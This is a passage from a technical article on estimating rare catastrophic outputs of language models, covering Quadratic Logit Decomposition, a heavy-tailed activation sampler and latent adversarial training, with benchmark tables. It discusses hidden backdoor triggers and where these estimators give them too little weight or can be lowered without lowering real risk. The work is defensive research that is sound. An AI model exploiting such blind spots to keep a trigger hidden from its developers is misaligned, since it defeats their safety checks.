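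This works less well for RSA-2048. The probability that a prompt with two random 1,024-bit numbers contains the factors is about 10⁻⁶¹⁶, too small for any practical weight to produce a noticeable penalty. The developer would have to define the distribution by a condition, such as "prompts that contain the factors", and separately estimate how likely that condition is in deployment, as in Hubinger's formula. Hilton suggests an estimator might be able to use such a definition without producing an example.

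### A dilemma about unreachable states

One proposal from the Alignment Research Center models the activations one layer at a time. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over inputs, computes the mean and covariance of the next layer's activations, approximates them with a Gaussian that has that mean and covariance, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. The developer would choose the input Gaussian that gives the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate.

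The center considers any such layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed, partly because each layer's model does not retain how earlier layers computed their values. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again at the next layer and compares the two answers. They always match, but the estimator treats them as independent coin flips and gives a match a probability of one half. A network that failed whenever 40 such comparisons all matched would always fail, yet its estimated probability of failure would be about 10⁻¹².

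The center's other objection concerns whether any input can produce the activations being weighted. If the distribution over activations covers only states that some input produces, the estimate is exact for some distribution of inputs. It can then be above zero only if those inputs include one that fails, and finding out whether one exists may be infeasible. If the distribution over activations also covers states that no input produces, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a model might check that its own activations are consistent with each other. The check always passes on real inputs, but the estimator would predict that it sometimes fails.

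The center tentatively proposes giving up on a full distribution and estimating from summary properties, such as means and covariances, even if no actual distribution has them. For LAT, this suggests that excluding every unreachable state could be a mistake even for an estimator, because doing so can bring back the problem of finding the trigger.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton turned these ideas into a testable method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It estimates how often a chosen token, which stands in for a catastrophe, will be the model's most likely next token. It uses the vector of activations **v** that the model computes just before it gives each token a score, or logit.

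QLD first records **v** for *n* random prompts and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ. It then "whitens" the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated:

$$u=A^{-1}(v-\mu),\qquad AA^{\top}=\Sigma$$

Next, it finds the shortest whitened vector that makes the model choose the target token, and takes the direction *d* of that vector. It splits each sample into a part along *d* and a remainder:

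$$a_i=(d\cdot u_i)\,d,\qquad b_i=u_i-a_i$$

Finally, it combines every *a* with every *b* and reports the share of combinations that would make the model choose the target token:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j):\ a_i+b_j\in S\}$$

Here *S* is the set of whitened vectors that lead to the target token. Wu and Hilton used 65,536 prompts, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting step avoids checking them one by one. Only the combinations that rejoin two parts of the same sample, one in 65,536, are sure to come from a prompt. Many of the others may match no input.

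The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose real activations take four equally common values, written as (*a*, *b*):

$$(\sqrt2,\,0),\quad(-\sqrt2,\,0),\quad(0,\,\sqrt2),\quad(0,\,-\sqrt2)$$

The two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A model that fails only when *a* + *b* is at least 2 would never fail on a real point, because the highest sum for any real point is about 1.41. But QLD estimates a failure rate of 1/16, because one of the 16 combinations is (√2, √2), which sums to 2.83. Grant and colleagues also got a point outside their disc by combining coordinates from two real points.

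Dependence between the two parts can also make the estimate too low. Suppose both jump to 5 on the same one-in-a-million prompts, and the model fails when they sum to 10. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁶, but multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻¹². A sample of 65,536 prompts would probably include none of these, and QLD would then return zero.

QLD's advantage over counting depends on both parts contributing to the failure. In Wu and Hilton's Gaussian examples, detecting a failure with probability *p* takes about *p*^(−1/2) samples if the parts contribute equally, but about 1/*p* if only one part determines the failure. For *p* = 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples in the first case and 100 million in the second. A trigger that works through a single switch is close to the second case. If the switch is at 0 in every sampled prompt, it is also at 0 in practically every combination, so QLD gives the trigger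 no weight.

### How the estimates compared with the truth

Wu and Hilton tested QLD on language models with one, two and four layers, whose activations have 512 dimensions. They used eight distributions of prompts, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words and fragments of Python code, and sampled the token at each position independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to measure the true probabilities, then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model roughly 65,536 times, too few for simple counting to work.

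They compared QLD with two methods that search for inputs. These sample from a distribution *q* that makes the target token more likely than the original distribution *p* does, then weight each success by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) to correct for the change. One method adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, and the other takes a random walk through whole prompts. A simpler baseline fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the loss is

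$$\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

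Input search performed best overall, and QLD lost much of its advantage over a constant guess in the deeper models. More samples improved QLD, but it levelled off while still worse than input search, so its independence assumption was limiting it. The Gaussian fit was barely better than a constant. Hilton explains that the typical values of the scores were a poor guide to their tails, which matter for rare events.

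These losses don't show whether each method's estimates were too high or too low. Many estimates were exactly zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve, *aP̂*ᶜ + *b*. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities of other target tokens, which a developer facing a real hidden trigger would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions, but without the curve. They also fixed an error in the QLD code. Input search now came last and often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never had this problem, but it tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest tokens.

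### A sampler with heavier tails

Parulekar and Liu's method replaces QLD's recombination with a random search through activation space. It starts with 2,000 whitened activations from real prompts and scores each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-scoring other token. It keeps the top 40%, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting any score fall below the cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats until the target token scores highest. The probability estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. With 40% kept each time, reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

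The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, which determines how much weight extreme states get. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a Gaussian but has much heavier tails. The hidden trigger in the earlier example lay 60 standard deviations from ordinary prompts. If it has a whitened coordinate to itself, its probability is about 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ under a Gaussian but about 10⁻⁸ under this Student-t distribution.

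But the heavier tails apply to every coordinate, whether or not it carries a trigger. With 4,096 coordinates, about one state in 10,000 would have some coordinate at least that far out, usually one unrelated to any trigger. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the extreme activations their sampler finds may not match any sequence of tokens. They reduce this problem by fitting the distribution to real activations, but consider it a fundamental limitation of all such methods, including QLD.

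The fitted distribution can also give real failures too little weight. On hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model, 92% of the probability estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a Gaussian. With a Student-t distribution, the share was 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and about zero at three. On Python and English prompts, the choice of fitted distribution made little difference. This check used only 12 target tokens per distribution, so 8% is a single token. That token's estimate was no longer so low when the fit allowed coordinates to be extreme together, which suggests that the error came from assuming the coordinates were independent.

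Whether the new sampler beats QLD depends on which errors cost more. Under Wu and Hilton's loss, an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. For errors of a factor of a thousand, the costs are 992 and 5.9. Parulekar and Liu built an adjustable loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. It can treat both kinds of error alike or punish underestimates about as heavily as Wu and Hilton's loss does. The average losses for one, two and four layers were:

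| Method | Both errors alike | Underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 7.9 / 2,017 / 857 |
| New sampler | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |
| Better of the two input searches | 225 / 443 / 380 | 83,800 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

The new sampler was more accurate than QLD on average, but it occasionally underestimated severely, so it did worse when the scoring penalized underestimates more heavily. Its lead in average accuracy is less certain than it looks, because a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ appeared only about four times in the reference runs, which gives the "true" value itself an error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, the sampler no longer beat QLD on every model. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token.

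### Bias in an estimate that a model trains against

A developer could train a model to lower such an estimate. When the estimate comes from input search, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, as Wu and Hilton note, because the model is trained on the failing inputs that the search finds. QLD and the new sampler need no failing inputs, so training against their estimates could in principle reduce failures that no search can find.

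LAT is already a crude version of this. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* relates it to a model in which states are real activations plus Gaussian noise. The density of the noise depends only on its length, so a ball of radius ε contains exactly the states above some density. LAT looks for the worst state in the ball and ignores how likely each one is. An adversary that took likelihood into account would instead maximize the logarithm of density times failure score:

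$$\max_{\delta}\ \log c(h+\delta)-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This resembles Jermyn's idea of charging the adversary for the length of its edits, but with the length squared. Such an adversary still leaves distant triggers alone, so removing the hard limit doesn't ensure coverage if the assumed distribution gives the trigger too little weight.

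To see what bias does in training, let *p̂*(*a*) be the probability that an estimator gives to state *a*, and let *R* again be the set of reachable states, extended to include near-reachable ones. The estimate has two parts:

$$\hat P=\underbrace{\sum_{a\in R}\hat p(a)\,c(a)}_{\text{failures that prompts can cause}}+\underbrace{\sum_{a\notin R}\hat p(a)\,c(a)}_{\text{impossible failures}}$$

If an estimate is too high because it includes impossible failures, training will make the model less capable in order to remove them. If it is too low because the estimator gives a trigger's state almost no weight, training will barely penalize the failure that the trigger causes. QLD's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens, so training against QLD could be most over-conservative about the rarest failures. The new sampler's worst underestimates would weaken the penalty on failures that do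 occur by a factor of a thousand or more.

Training against an estimate that is too high can also leave a trigger in place. Suppose a trigger has a true probability of 10⁻⁹, but the estimator assigns it 10⁻¹³ and assigns impossible failures a total of 10⁻⁶. The overall estimate is a thousand times too high, yet removing the impossible failures lowers it ten million times as much as removing the trigger. Parulekar and Liu describe QLD's upward bias as a hedge against missed failures. That makes sense when a developer uses the estimate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but in training it matters which states have the extra probability. If the estimate is ten times too high for every state, the developer can correct for this by dividing the penalty by ten.

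Weighting prevents one problem in LAT, where a model can weaken perturbations of a fixed size ε by scaling up its activations. QLD rescales its samples by their own covariance, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves the estimate unchanged. But training could still lower the estimate without lowering the true risk, for instance by making a failure depend on values that the estimator wrongly treats as independent.

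Gradient descent would also need a smoothed version of QLD's estimate, because the estimate is a count and doesn't change when the weights change slightly. The estimate would have to be repeated as the activations change during training, and each repeat takes 65,536 runs of the model at the sample size Wu and Hilton used.

None of these groups reports having trained a language model against such an estimate. Wu and Hilton only propose doing so, and Parulekar and Liu call their method "diagnostic rather than defensive". The other recent estimators that Parulekar and Liu review are also used to measure rare outputs, not to train against them. Hilton's team has since turned to theory, starting with simple networks with random weights. According to Parulekar and Liu, the resulting methods can estimate some rare events in wide networks better than random sampling does, but their guarantees don't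 extend to trained language models.
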